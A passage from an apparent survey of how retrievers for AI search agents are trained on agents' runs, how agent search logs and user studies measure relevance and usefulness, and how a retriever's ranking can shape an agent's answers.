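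LRAT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, relies on the agent's choices. The agent sees the first 64 tokens of each of ten results. If it opens the *Urban Cowboy* page, that page becomes the positive and the nine unopened results become negatives. A second language model then reads what the agent wrote immediately after opening the page, and discards the positive if the agent didn't use the page. On BrowseComp-Plus, this filter kept 97.2% of the opened documents that people had labelled as evidence, but also 74.8% of the other opened documents. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some of these other documents helped the agent in ways the labels don't cover, though the filter may also be lenient.

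Finally, LRAT gives each positive a weight that depends on $l$, the number of tokens of reasoning that follow it:

$$w=\frac{1}{\mu}\left(1-2^{-l/\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the median reasoning length and $\mu$ makes the average weight 1. Before division by $\mu$, the weight is 0.5 for reasoning of median length, 0.75 for reasoning twice as long and 0.94 for reasoning four times as long. The idea comes from web search, where time spent on a page is used as a sign of interest. Zhou and colleagues used one agent, four retrievers and 10,000 questions to collect 26,482 successful runs, which yielded 91,713 training pairs.

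AgentIR takes only the sub-queries and reasoning from the agent, and gets its labels from a language model's ranking of documents. For each sub-query, Chen and colleagues retrieved 50 documents and added those already known to support the answer to the whole question. A language model given the sub-query, the question and the correct answer then ranked them all. The top document became the positive and the bottom seven became negatives. The retriever receives the agent's latest reasoning with each sub-query, so it can learn to use the purpose of a search as well as its wording. The training set had only 5,238 examples, all from runs that ended in the right answer.

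The fourth method lets a document's relevance change during a run. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's value as what it adds to the documents the agent has already read. Once the agent has opened and used the *Urban Cowboy* page, that page becomes a negative for its later searches. This is close to Harter's idea that a leaflet ranks first before someone reads it and last afterwards. In the contrastive loss, ITER gives such redundant documents a weight of 3, documents the agent opened and found useless a weight of 1, and results it never opened a weight of 0.3. At ITER's temperature of 0.02, the weight of 3 is equivalent to adding $0.02\ln 3\approx0.022$ to a redundant document's cosine similarity to the query, so training pushes it down harder.

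| Method | What the retriever receives | Who or what picks the positive |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic-R | User's question, sub-query | The answer key, then Qwen2.5-72B |
| LRAT | Sub-query | The agent, checked by a language model |
| AgentIR | Sub-query, latest reasoning | A language model that has the correct answer |
| ITER | User's question, latest reasoning, current and earlier sub-queries | The agent at that point in the run, checked by a language model |

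The last three methods also use the answer key, since they normally train only on successful runs. None of the four methods uses feedback from users on whether a document helped.

### What the training gained

Agentic-R raised the average accuracy of the agent it was trained with from 41.7% with E5 to 45.0% across seven question sets. It also beat REPLUG (41.8%), a retriever trained on how much each passage helps a language model produce the right answer in a single step. With two agents that had no part in its training, it beat the next best retriever by about two points. The agent it was trained with also needed about 10% fewer searches with Agentic-R than with REPLUG on HotpotQA, and 15% fewer on another question set.

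Liu and colleagues then left out one kind of judgement at a time. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points without the test of final answers and by 1.7 points without the language model's scores. The scores, which rate ordinary relevance to the sub-query, therefore contributed more than the agent's success did, even though the method was meant to capture more than ordinary relevance.

AgentIR had larger gains on harder questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, the accuracy of the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch changed as follows when Chen and colleagues added the reasoning and the training to a Qwen3 embedding model with 4 billion parameters:

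| | Sub-query only | Sub-query and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 55.5% |
| After training | 59.4% | 66.3% |

With another agent, GLM-4.7, adding the reasoning to the untrained model barely raised accuracy (50.5% to 50.9%), but training with it raised accuracy to 64.7%. This fits the earlier argument that extra context helps reliably only if the training examples included it.

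Giving the retriever more context sometimes lowered accuracy. When it also received all the earlier sub-queries and reasoning, Tongyi's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.1%, and adding the retrieved documents lowered it to 60.0%. The agent's latest reasoning already covered over 40% of the clues from the whole run and tended to leave out failed guesses.

Agentic-R scored 44.7% in these tests, below the untrained Qwen3 model. This is weak evidence about its labels, because it started from a different model and was trained on questions with only about two steps. To isolate the effect of Agentic-R's input, Chen and colleagues trained their own model on the same input, the user's question and the sub-query. That model reached 63.3%, compared with 59.4% when trained on the sub-query alone. Sending the user's question to the retriever therefore helps, though less than sending the agent's reasoning.

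ITER's developers compared several of these retrievers on InfoSeek-Eval and BrowseComp-Plus, using Tongyi-DeepResearch as the agent. InfoSeek-Eval has 300 new questions of the same kind as those used to train LRAT and ITER, drawn from the same Wikipedia collection. BrowseComp-Plus has a different kind of question and a different document collection.

| Retriever | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
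|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, before training on runs | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| LRAT 0.6B | 72.0% | 43.7% |
| ITER 0.6B, sub-query only | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| ITER 0.6B | 78.7% | 49.2% |
| AgentIR 4B | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| ITER 4B | 80.3% | 51.2% |

When ITER was given the same input as LRAT, its labels made no difference on InfoSeek-Eval and added 1.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of ITER's lead over LRAT depends on its extra input. The labels matter more with that input, because the retriever then has a record of what the agent has already looked for. Removing redundant documents from the negatives lowered the full version's score from 49.2% to 43.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but raised it by 0.3 points on InfoSeek-Eval.

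### Why BM25 produced the most correct runs

The first row of that table is awkward for the case for training on runs. On the kind of question LRAT trained on, BM25 beat it by five points without any training at all. Zhou and colleagues' own count of runs shows the same advantage. They gave the agent the same 10,000 questions with each retriever:

| Retriever | Correct | Incorrect | Not completed |
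|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 7,674 | 1,872 | 454 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 5,913 | 2,062 | 2,025 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B | 6,354 | 2,121 | 1,525 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 6,541 | 2,082 | 1,377 |

The last column is 10,000 minus the completed runs. Differences in the number of unfinished runs account for over four-fifths of BM25's lead over each of the other retrievers. With the embedding models, the agent gave only slightly more wrong answers, but it failed to finish far more often. It also searched more, with 17 to 20 searches per completed run compared with 13 for BM25. One possible reason is that rewording a query changes BM25's results more than an embedding model's. Chen and colleagues analysed the successful runs from all four retrievers for ITER and found that, from the eighth search on, an average of only 3.9 of the ten results were new. They didn't give separate figures for BM25, so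 this explanation is a guess.

Several features of the set-up suit BM25. It can match the agent's quoted keywords exactly. The documents were pieces of Wikipedia of at most 512 tokens, and Meng and colleagues found that BM25 did best on short passages. The questions have single answers, and finding them often means following names from page to page. The short snippets may also matter, because the agent could easily pass over a passage whose useful part came after the first 64 tokens. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether this favours either kind of retriever.

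*SAGE* supports the keyword explanation. In tests with the agent DR Tulu, BM25 reached 81.2% on short-answer questions about scientific papers, while two embedding models reached 63.0% and 49.3%. On open-ended questions, such as requests for related work, the better embedding model found slightly more of the right papers than BM25.

Zhou and colleagues say the problem is that retrievers are trained on human behaviour, but BM25 did best in the count of runs without learning from anyone's judgements, which suggests a narrower explanation. The embedding models may have struggled more because of the form of the agent's queries than because of whose idea of relevance they had learned. On InfoSeek-Eval, training on runs may mainly have taught an embedding model to handle keywords as well as BM25 already did.

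That can't be the full explanation, because LRAT beat BM25 by 12.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's long documents, which BM25 handles badly on its usual settings. But LRAT also beat the embedding model it started from by 11.3 points on the same documents.

### Whether this aligns the retriever with the agent

The argument for training a retriever on an agent's runs is that the agent is the one reading the documents, so its behaviour should show which ones it needs. A retriever trained on that behaviour should then learn the agent's standard of relevance.

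When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the search results, the agent opened documents fairly evenly across the ranks, whereas people's clicks cluster at the top. LRAT can therefore treat opening a document as evidence of relevance without the correction for position that click logs need. But the agent chooses from snippets and can overlook a useful document. Of ITER's 67,934 positives, 26.7% were documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent opened only after a later search.

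At the same rate of delay, about 3% of LRAT's negatives ($0.267/9$), rather than a quarter, would be documents that the agent later found useful, because there are about nine unopened results for every opened one. ITER also collected its runs with an interface that listed earlier results separately, which may have changed how often the agent went back to them. Useful documents that the agent never opens are a more serious problem, because nothing in the record would show that labelling them as negatives was a mistake.

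Reasoning length is a weaker sign of relevance. Agents write more after opening documents that people labelled as evidence, and in runs that end correctly, but they might also write more about a document that is confusing or contradicts an earlier one. In the anticoagulant search, the agent might need one line of reasoning to get the answer from the dosing table, and a page to analyse a rambling article. LRAT's weight would then give the article more influence on what the retriever learns, though it doesn't change which document is the positive for a given search.

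Zhou and colleagues also trained retrievers on runs that ended in a wrong answer, an approach that can be used when no answer key exists. On BrowseComp-Plus, the three agents they tested got 61% to 77% of the gain they got from the same amount of data from correct runs. This is encouraging for developers who want to learn from real users' tasks. It also means that the labels depend more on what the agent chose to read than on whether its answer was right. If the agent regularly settles for the general guideline on anticoagulants, a retriever trained on its runs will keep ranking that guideline first.

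The answer key is also an imperfect guide, because an agent can be right without using what it retrieved. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The evidence needed to answer 3,321 of them was missing. An agent in training still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory in most cases.

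Agentic-R's training used Wikipedia from the same year. HotpotQA, one of its two question sources, is among the datasets in which Zhao and colleagues found missing evidence. If the agent already knows an answer, all 20 passages can pass the test, even useless ones, and only the language model's score separates them. That may be why removing the score did more harm than removing the test.

### Feedback loops when both are in training

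Training can also alternate between the agent and the retriever. In Agentic-R, the agent trains with the current retriever, its new runs supply labels for training the next retriever, and the agent then trains with that one. The second round helped, but a third slightly lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues simulated a similar cycle in which only the retriever changed, and both success and recall rose steadily.

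An early mistake in training can prevent later runs from producing the evidence needed to correct it. Suppose the dosing table ranks eighth and the agent opens it in only one of ten runs where it is relevant. In the other nine, the table counts as a negative, so training pushes it down to 12th. The agent sees only the top ten results, so it never opens the table again and later runs can't show that the table was useful. Average accuracy could still rise throughout if only a few users need the table. Neither cycle was tested for such losses, so the rising averages don't rule them out.

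How easily this happens depends on where the candidates come from. Agentic-R labels only the 20 passages that its previous retriever ranked highest. A lower-ranked passage can't become a positive until a new retriever or sub-query brings it into the top 20. AgentIR is less exposed because it adds documents already known to be useful, whether or not the retriever found them. When ITER collects runs, it fetches 100 results and shows the agent the first ten that are new. Both methods keep documents that the current retriever ranks low among the candidates, but AgentIR's needs questions whose supporting documents someone has already identified.

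The agent's habits can affect AgentIR in a different way. The reasoning the agent sends to the retriever includes guesses, such as that a music style with a "euphoric finale" is progressive house. A good guess leads straight to the right documents, but a bad one could bring back documents that make it look better supported than it is. Chen and colleagues trained the retriever only on successful runs, in which the guesses were probably better than average, so it may have learned to give guesses too much weight.

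*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent and a reranker at the same time. The reranker earns a reward for placing a passage that contains the benchmark's answer near the top. If it does this well enough, it also earns a reward for the quality of the agent's final answer. When none of the candidates contains the benchmark's answer, the reward depends only on the quality of the final answer. Zeng and colleagues combined the two rewards because each is misleading on its own. The final answer depends on many searches and on the agent's reasoning, while matching the answer's text misses passages that only help with an intermediate step, such as one that names Hawaii's sixth governor.

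Across seven sets of questions, an agent and reranker trained together scored an F1 of 0.568. The score was 0.553 with a reranker trained on ordinary relevance labels and kept fixed while the agent trained, and 0.546 without a reranker. Joint training helped, but the gain is small compared with the risk that the two components adopt each other's tendencies. Moving every candidate that contained the answer to the top, which requires knowing the answer, raised the score to 0.626.

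Keeping one component fixed has a drawback too. In *OASES* (2026), a model judges during the run whether the evidence gathered so far supports the correct answer. This judge gave more reliable feedback when trained alongside the agent than when frozen, because a frozen judge doesn't adapt as the agent's way of searching changes. Training against correct answers kept the judge from learning to favour whatever the agent already did. Open-ended tasks for real users have no correct answer to use in this way.

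There is good evidence that the retrievers learned more than the quirks of a single agent. LRAT and ITER both trained only on runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch. LRAT raised success on BrowseComp-Plus in 11 of 12 combinations of agent and starting retriever, and made no difference in the twelfth. The smaller version of ITER beat LRAT with all six agents on both sets of questions. AgentIR's gains also carried over to two other agents. The agents also mostly needed fewer steps, and they weren't just giving up sooner, because they answered more questions correctly.

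The most convincing reply is that the trained retrievers found more of the documents that the students had labelled as evidence. With the Tongyi agent on BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained Qwen3 model found 47.9% of them, LRAT 59.6% and ITER 66.1%, though neither LRAT nor ITER had trained on those labels. On these questions, learning from an agent's behaviour brought the retrievers closer to human judgements of relevance. The agreement may not extend to questions without a single right answer, where agents and people have more room to differ over what is useful.

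### Task success as relevance for tools, agents and past runs

Besides documents, agents may search for tools, other agents to take over part of a task, or records of how someone solved a similar task. A tool or agent can do the job badly even if its description matches the request perfectly, so it makes sense to judge relevance by the results of using it.

For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 agents from public marketplaces and had candidate agents attempt 2,952 tasks. An LLM judge graded the results from 1 to 5, and agents that scored at least 4 on a task counted as relevant to it. Wu and colleagues gave less credit for successes that an agent's documentation didn't lead them to expect, since such successes might be less reliable. The best retriever, trained to find tools, reached an nDCG of only 37.5 out of 100 for its top five results. BM25 scored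 32.4 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model scored 25.3.

These scores support the claim that descriptions are a poor guide to performance, but the way agents were selected for testing complicates them. Wu and colleagues ran only the top 20 candidates for each task, chosen with a mixture of three retrievers. Those three retrievers are among the four highest scorers for the top five results. A capable agent that all three missed would have no label, like a document outside TREC's pools.

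In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of past runs from which agents can retrieve a few steps of another agent's work. They labelled each extract by its model utility, meaning how much better the agent did with it than without it. This needs no answer key because the test environment checks the result. But a label based on one attempt can mislead, because an agent that failed the first time might have succeeded on a second try without help.

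Kim and colleagues' reranker also receives details of the agent that produced the extract and the agent that will read it. The producer's details should let it learn which agents are reliable, and the reader's details let it tailor results to that agent. None of its features describe the person who set the task, so it doesn't tailor results to them. The store keeps only successful runs, so an agent can't look up other agents' failures.

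### Searching raw text in order of relevance

Some agents search the raw text of a collection with commands such as grep instead of relying on a retriever's short list. They can find any document that contains the right words, however low a retriever would rank it. But these commands don't rank documents by relevance, so the agent may reach the useful ones late, or miss them when the output is too long to show in full.

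*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) presents an agent that searches this way but uses relevance scores to set the order. The agent first sends the user's original question to an embedding model, which writes a ranked list of documents to a file. The search command then goes through the documents in that order, one at a time. In the fullest version, the embedding model also reorders up to 500 matching excerpts, and the agent sees the top 30.

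On 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding retriever only | 55% | 68.0 |
| Raw text search, no ranking | 78% | 99.1 |
| Raw text search in ranked order | 80% | 29.8 |
| The same, with matching excerpts reordered | 84% | 23.9 |

Ordering the documents improves the score by two points, which is only two of the 100 questions, but it greatly reduces the number of tool calls. A weak notion of relevance does less damage here than in an ordinary retriever, because even if the dosing table ranks 60th on the list, a search for "kidney" and the name of the mother's drug can still find it.

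A low score from the embedding model can still keep the agent from finding a document. The search covers only the documents on the list until the agent asks for a new one, and common words can produce far more than 30 matches. The agent also has to know which words to search for. If it has dropped the mention of kidneys from the daughter's request, it has no reason to search for "kidney".

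## Logs of search agents and studies of their users

Most of the experiments so far used benchmark questions with known answers. People also give search agents tasks of their own, and researchers have studied this through server logs, donated conversations and interviews.

### The DeepResearchGym logs

DeepResearchGym is an open search service for people who build research agents. It runs an embedding retriever over two fixed collections of web pages. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed the 14.44 million requests the service received between June and December 2025.

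A log entry contains the query, the number of documents requested, the time and the client's internet address, but not the task. Ning and colleagues therefore had to infer which queries belonged together. They had GPT-5 nano, a small language model, judge whether the queries in each of about 200,000 pairs served the same task. They then trained a classifier on these judgements and used it to group the log into 3.97 million sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes. The classifier matched GPT-5 nano's judgement on 94% of new pairs. The researchers also read 100 sessions, set aside four very long ones, and found that each of the other 96 had a single objective.

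GPT-5 nano also sorted about 113,000 sessions by intent. In 89% of them the agent was looking for facts, such as "Who owns Handi-Snacks?", in 7% the question needed reasoning, and in 4% it was about how to do something. These shares cover only sessions with two to ten queries, which excludes the nearly half of all sessions that had just one. The labels describe what the agent searched for, which can differ from the user's intent. If the daughter's agent searched for the right dose of an anticoagulant, the session would count as fact-seeking, although she is preparing for a decision.

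In fact-seeking sessions, 34% of agents' new queries only reworded the previous one, as when "Who owns Handi-Snacks" followed "Handi-Snacks parent company". By the ninth step the share was 43%, though some of this rise may be a selection effect, since agents that find their answer early stop searching. On average, 78% of the documents in the result lists before and after a rewording were in both lists, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect of the topic. An agent can't make up for a retriever's faults by rewording its query if the retriever returns nearly the same list.

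To see whether agents build on what they retrieve, Ning and colleagues measured how many of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results. If $N_k$ is the set of words in query $k+1$ that were not in query $k$, and $E_i$ is the set of words in the documents returned at step $i$, the measure is

$$\frac{|N_k\cap(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_k)|}{|N_k|}$$

The log doesn't store the documents, so the researchers sent the queries to the service again. The average was 54%, or 49% when they counted only the latest results.

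The 54% could underestimate how much agents learn from their results, because the researchers set the measure to zero when a query adds no new words. This lowers the average for repetitions to 21%. Without repetitions, the overall average would be 70%. The 54% could also be an overestimate, because the researchers didn't compare it with what chance would produce, and pages on a subject tend to contain the words that anyone would use to search for it. If the daughter's agent added "kidney" to its second query, the word would probably be in the general guideline it had just retrieved, but it was also in her request. The log doesn't contain the request, so it can't show where the agent got the word.

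### No clicks and no users

The operator of a web search engine can record clicks, but DeepResearchGym sends the documents' text to the client's program, and its operator can't see which documents the agent then opens on the client's computer. Developers who mine runs for training labels can see this because they run the agent themselves.

The end of a session is weak evidence of whether the search results were useful. An agent that stops after one query may have found the answer or given up, and one that repeats a query may be stuck or checking a fact. The log doesn't record whether the final answer was right or whether anyone was pleased with it, so it contains no judgement of usefulness by the agent or the user.

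Some agents depend heavily on the top of the ranking, because an agent that asks for one document per query reads only the top result. In 92% of logged sessions, the agent asked for one, five or ten documents per query, and it changed that number during the session in only 1.4% of sessions.

The traffic may also differ from that of consumer products. It came from 558 addresses, or about 26,000 requests per address. Many people can share an address, but this much traffic to a research service suggests a lot of automated experiments. Ning and colleagues looked for benchmark traffic by comparing a million of the queries with the questions in four benchmarks, and fewer than 0.4% were close matches. However, an agent breaks a benchmark question into sub-queries that may look nothing like it, so this check could miss many benchmark runs. The share in ordinary use could be quite different from the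 89% found on this service.

### How ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek search

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, had access to what users wrote. European law lets people obtain a copy of the data that a company holds on them, and 613 people used this right to donate 171,264 conversations with four products. The averages below are for prompts that led to a search:

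| Product | Queries per prompt | Links returned per query | Share of returned links cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.55 | 9 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5 | 34.1% |

Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than about 15. A shorter query can omit words without losing anything that matters, since prompts can include greetings, formatting instructions and other words that don't help a search. The agents also used earlier messages. About 30% of the words in their first queries appeared in the latest prompt, and about 80% appeared in the conversation history. Later queries were more specific, with added dates, places and names. For Grok, a good share of the new words came from search results, but ChatGPT and Claude still took most of theirs from the conversation.

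Amani and colleagues didn't measure whether the words that agents left out mattered to the user. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they sent 1,000 of the prompts to a model from each company. Where a model chose to search, they also had it answer without searching. Another language model then graded, from 1 to 5, how well each answer addressed the request:

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Grade without search | Grade with search |
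|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 3.26 | 4.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.85 | 3.72 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.48 | 3.74 |

If searching usually pulled an agent away from the request, the grades should fall, but they fell only for Claude. Claude also searched most often, so it may have searched for many prompts it could have answered better from memory. The grades are rough, since the judge came within one point of the median human grade for 77% of the 30 answers sampled. The judge also saw only what the user had written, so it could not detect needs the user left out.

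Citations are an unreliable substitute for clicks as a sign of which pages an agent relied on. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the support for between 14% and 53% of claims was in pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. A developer who treated uncited pages as irrelevant would mislabel many that the agent probably used.

### Whether the user's situation reaches the search

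Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, tested how an agent's searches change when a different person makes the same request, which the donated conversations can't show. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one fact about the user. In one pair, a student is planning a two-week backpacking trip through Southeast Asia, and the last sentence is "I am male" in one prompt and "I am female" in the other. A language model then judged whether the agent's searches and its final recommendations suited one version of the user, the other, both or neither.

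The final recommendations scored 0.83 and the searches 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the two versions and 1 means that each version got what suited it. When prompts contained two such facts, none of the 266 search requests reflected both, but 25 of the 29 reports that the model could classify did.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.15 overstates the loss. The score for searches is an average over all of a run's requests, and many, such as a search for train times, don't need to reflect the user's sex. A run can also cover two facts in separate searches. Liu and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't on a common scale. The labels are also uncertain, since two human reviewers agreed on only 8 of 13 items in an early check.

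Still, the results suggest that agents do much the same research for different people and adapt the advice when they write it up. This works if the shared results include what each person needs. The daughter's agent might take the kidney disease into account when it writes its answer, but if its searches returned only general guidelines, it would have to supply the dose from memory.

In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth, some to resilience, and some gave no priority. Of the 24 reports written with a priority, 21 focused on it. But the OpenAI agent's search words overlapped by 43% on average, both between runs with the same prompt and between runs with different prompts. For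 the Anthropic agent, the overlap was 41% with the same prompt and 33% with different prompts, so the priority did affect its searches.

The agents also had to interpret the priority. Four of the OpenAI agent's reports ranked Microsoft higher on growth after allowing for risk or predictability, while two of the Anthropic agent's reports ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. In four runs about resilience, the Anthropic agent searched for the companies' credit ratings, cited pages about them and used them in its assessment, though a user worried about a recession might have wanted something else. With only six runs per agent and prompt, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the searches.

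### Relevance, usefulness and satisfaction in web search

Researchers compared relevance labels with users' opinions long before agents existed. In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007) found that users' satisfaction with Google's results correlated strongly with two relevance-based measures, precision and cumulative gain (nDCG without the discount for rank or the division by the best possible score). In the same year, Huffman and Hochster of Google reported a correlation of 0.73 between the relevance of the top three results and users' satisfaction, which accounts for about half of the variation in satisfaction. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) notes that most other studies didn't find such a strong connection. Even in Huffman and Hochster's data, more relevant results sometimes went with lower satisfaction.

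*When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016) describes a laboratory study in which outside assessors labelled relevance, while searchers reported usefulness and their own satisfaction for the same search tasks. The assessors' labels didn't always match what the searchers found useful, and a measure based on usefulness correlated better with satisfaction than one based on relevance. Usefulness in this sense is close to situational relevance.

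The assessors could judge usefulness too, as long as they saw more of the search's context. This suggests that much of an outsider's disadvantage comes from missing information, as with a labeller who sees only the daughter's sub-query.

These findings are harder to apply to agents. The people in the older studies looked at the search results themselves, so they could say which ones had helped. Someone who uses an agent mostly sees an answer with citations, and Sharma and Suchdev mention a study of AI answer engines in which participants clicked few of the citations.

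### What users of research agents value

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 computer scientists who already used research agents. Each brought five papers and three questions to MyScholarQA, a system that infers a profile of the user from the papers. For each question, the system then proposes changes to the report, such as an extra section on metrics, and the user decides which to keep. Finally, it searches for papers and writes the report.

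The users were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, which included statements in the profile, proposed changes and how the report carried out those changes. Balepur and colleagues then studied the complaints and found nine common problems. For example, many proposed changes would have narrowed the report too much, and parts of some reports were too vague. The system had done well on automatic measures, such as the accuracy of citations and how much of a correct answer the report contained, but those measures had not detected any of the nine problems.

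Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked. Each disliked output came with two that the same user had liked, so a model could be right two-thirds of the time by always predicting "liked". None of the models did significantly better than that, even though they had the same context as the users. This is a poor result for anyone who wants an LLM judge to stand in for the user, although a model trained on more examples might do better.

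The users rated the profile, the proposals and the report instead of the papers that the system retrieved, so the interviews don't show how well relevance labels predict satisfaction. A user may also value a source for reasons unrelated to the answer. In a study of *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a system that lets people trace claims back to their sources, one participant followed a piece of information to a small forum about studying abroad and found other things there that he valued. A measure of answer correctness would not capture that value.

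### Whether personal context helps

A system that knows the user might be able to fill in what a request leaves out. The same group tested several kinds of personal context in *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026). Over five weeks, 19 computer scientists accepted or rejected 8,103 changes that language models had proposed for research reports. In a follow-up study, 18 people wrote new questions, and GPT-4.1 proposed changes based on different information:

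| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Share of proposals that users accepted |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 81.7% |
| The question and the user's chosen papers | 68.2% |
| The question and rules that the user had written | 74.1% |
| The question and the user's past choices | 85.7% |

Papers and written rules made the proposals worse. In the main study, users had complained that some proposals forced a connection to their own research. Past choices may have helped slightly, although the margins of error overlap. Only 12% of the proposals based on past choices matched those based on the question alone, so using past choices gave users more good options even if it hardly raised the acceptance rate. All these figures measure what users expected to be useful, because they chose proposals before any report existed.

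In tests of MyScholarQA with simulated users, an LLM judge that saw the user's profile preferred the personalized proposals to the general ones in over 90% of comparisons. But five real users in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally.

Users' past choices also helped GPT-5 predict what they would accept. Its score (F1, averaged over accepted and rejected proposals) was 0.614 with examples from all users and 0.683 with the user's own history, compared with about 0.50 for random guesses. Five months later, 18 of the users went through some of their questions again. Their new choices predicted their original ones with a score of 0.672, about the same as GPT-5's 0.664 on those questions.

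Some of this inconsistency had good reasons. One user first wanted a report on fall detection to start with definitions because they suited the intended audience. Five months later, the same user rejected the definitions because they didn't need to be told what a fall is. A user profile can't determine who a particular report is for, and a relevance label based on the user's earlier choice would have been right only for the earlier purpose.

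### Whether clarifying questions help

An agent could ask what the user means, but none of the agents in Sharma and Suchdev's 36 runs asked what the user meant by "growth" or "resilience", and those that Wen and colleagues tested often guessed. Users don't always welcome questions. Those whom Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked having to explain their needs again for every request. In the interviews, people found it easier to choose from a list of proposed changes, and some wanted even more control.

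An agent's question can add only information that the user hasn't already given. The daughter had already mentioned her mother's kidney disease. If her agent had asked whether her mother had any other illnesses, she would have repeated herself, and the agent could have left out the detail again. The facts about the user were also in the prompt from the start in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

To fix this, an agent has to use the information when it searches. MyScholarQA includes the user's chosen changes in its instructions for writing both the search terms and the report. Balepur and colleagues compared it with the system it is based on, which received the same choices only as part of the question. In tests with simulated users, MyScholarQA's reports covered 91.4% of the expected content, compared with 88.9% for the original system. The gain is small, a language model did the grading, and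 the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better searches from that of better writing.

Other systems add personal context at different stages. *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that uses this context throughout, including in retrieval. The method in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) rewrites the request to suit the user without changing the agent. That could help someone who forgot to mention an illness, but the agent would still decide which details to put in its sub-queries.

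## How a retriever's notion of relevance affects an agent's conduct

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of the research on it concerns the goals a language model has learned, but an agent with the best of intentions could still fail the daughter if the dosing table never reached it. The argument that retrieval is an alignment problem has four steps:

1. An agent acts on what it reads.
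2. A ranking selects what it reads, and other parties' judgements have shaped that ranking.
3. Tests based on the same judgements can't reveal where those judgements fail the user.
4. An agent that is trying to serve its user may therefore serve someone else's standard without anyone noticing.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the claim that agents act on what they read. Good evidence also suggests that relevance labels shape a retriever's rankings, although pretraining and architecture matter too. The claim that tests can miss ranking errors rests partly on logic, as when one model both ranks the documents and grades the ranking. A test that checks the agent's final answers against an independent answer key can still reveal such errors. Researchers haven't measured how often people get worse help from agents as a result, so that conclusion remains a conjecture.

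### From training labels to answers

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested how changes in a retriever's training affect a language model's answers. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from. They retrained a small embedding retriever in many different ways. For one set of questions, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", they used documents about women as positive examples and documents about men as negative examples. For another set, on political disputes, they favoured conservative documents over liberal ones. They then connected 20 versions of the retriever per topic to six language models, keeping the models, questions and documents the same.

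The leaning of the answers, $R$, followed the leaning of the retriever, $E$, in a roughly straight line:

$$R = sE + L + \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the model's own leaning without documents, $s$ is its sensitivity to the retriever, and $\epsilon$ covers everything else. For the first set of questions, a leaning is the share of women minus the share of men. With the original retriever, Llama 405B's answers had a leaning of −0.64, or about 82% men if every answer named a man or a woman. A retriever with a leaning of 0.32 balanced the answers, even though it had 109 million parameters to the language model's 405 billion. The models were less sensitive on politics, and Google's Gemma models hardly responded to the retriever.

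Two retrievers can score about equally well against the usual relevance labels and still lead a model to quite different answers. On a standard group of test collections, the original retriever's nDCG for the first result was 0.526, and the retrievers that balanced the six models' answers on men and women scored between 0.519 and 0.528.

Kim and colleagues chose these leanings, and labels collected for other reasons may make a retriever lean less strongly. Their models also read only one document per question and couldn't search again, whereas an agent could.

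### The cost of choosing by a proxy

A retriever's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a document's value to the user. Suppose that the score $P$ and the true value $V$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $r$. Then

$$V = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is random variation unrelated to the score. If the retriever picks the highest-scoring of $n$ independent candidates, $Z$ averages out to zero, so the expected value of its choice is $r$ times the expected highest score. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for that score:

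$$E[\max P]\approx\bigl(0.2069\ln(\ln n)+0.942\bigr)^4$$

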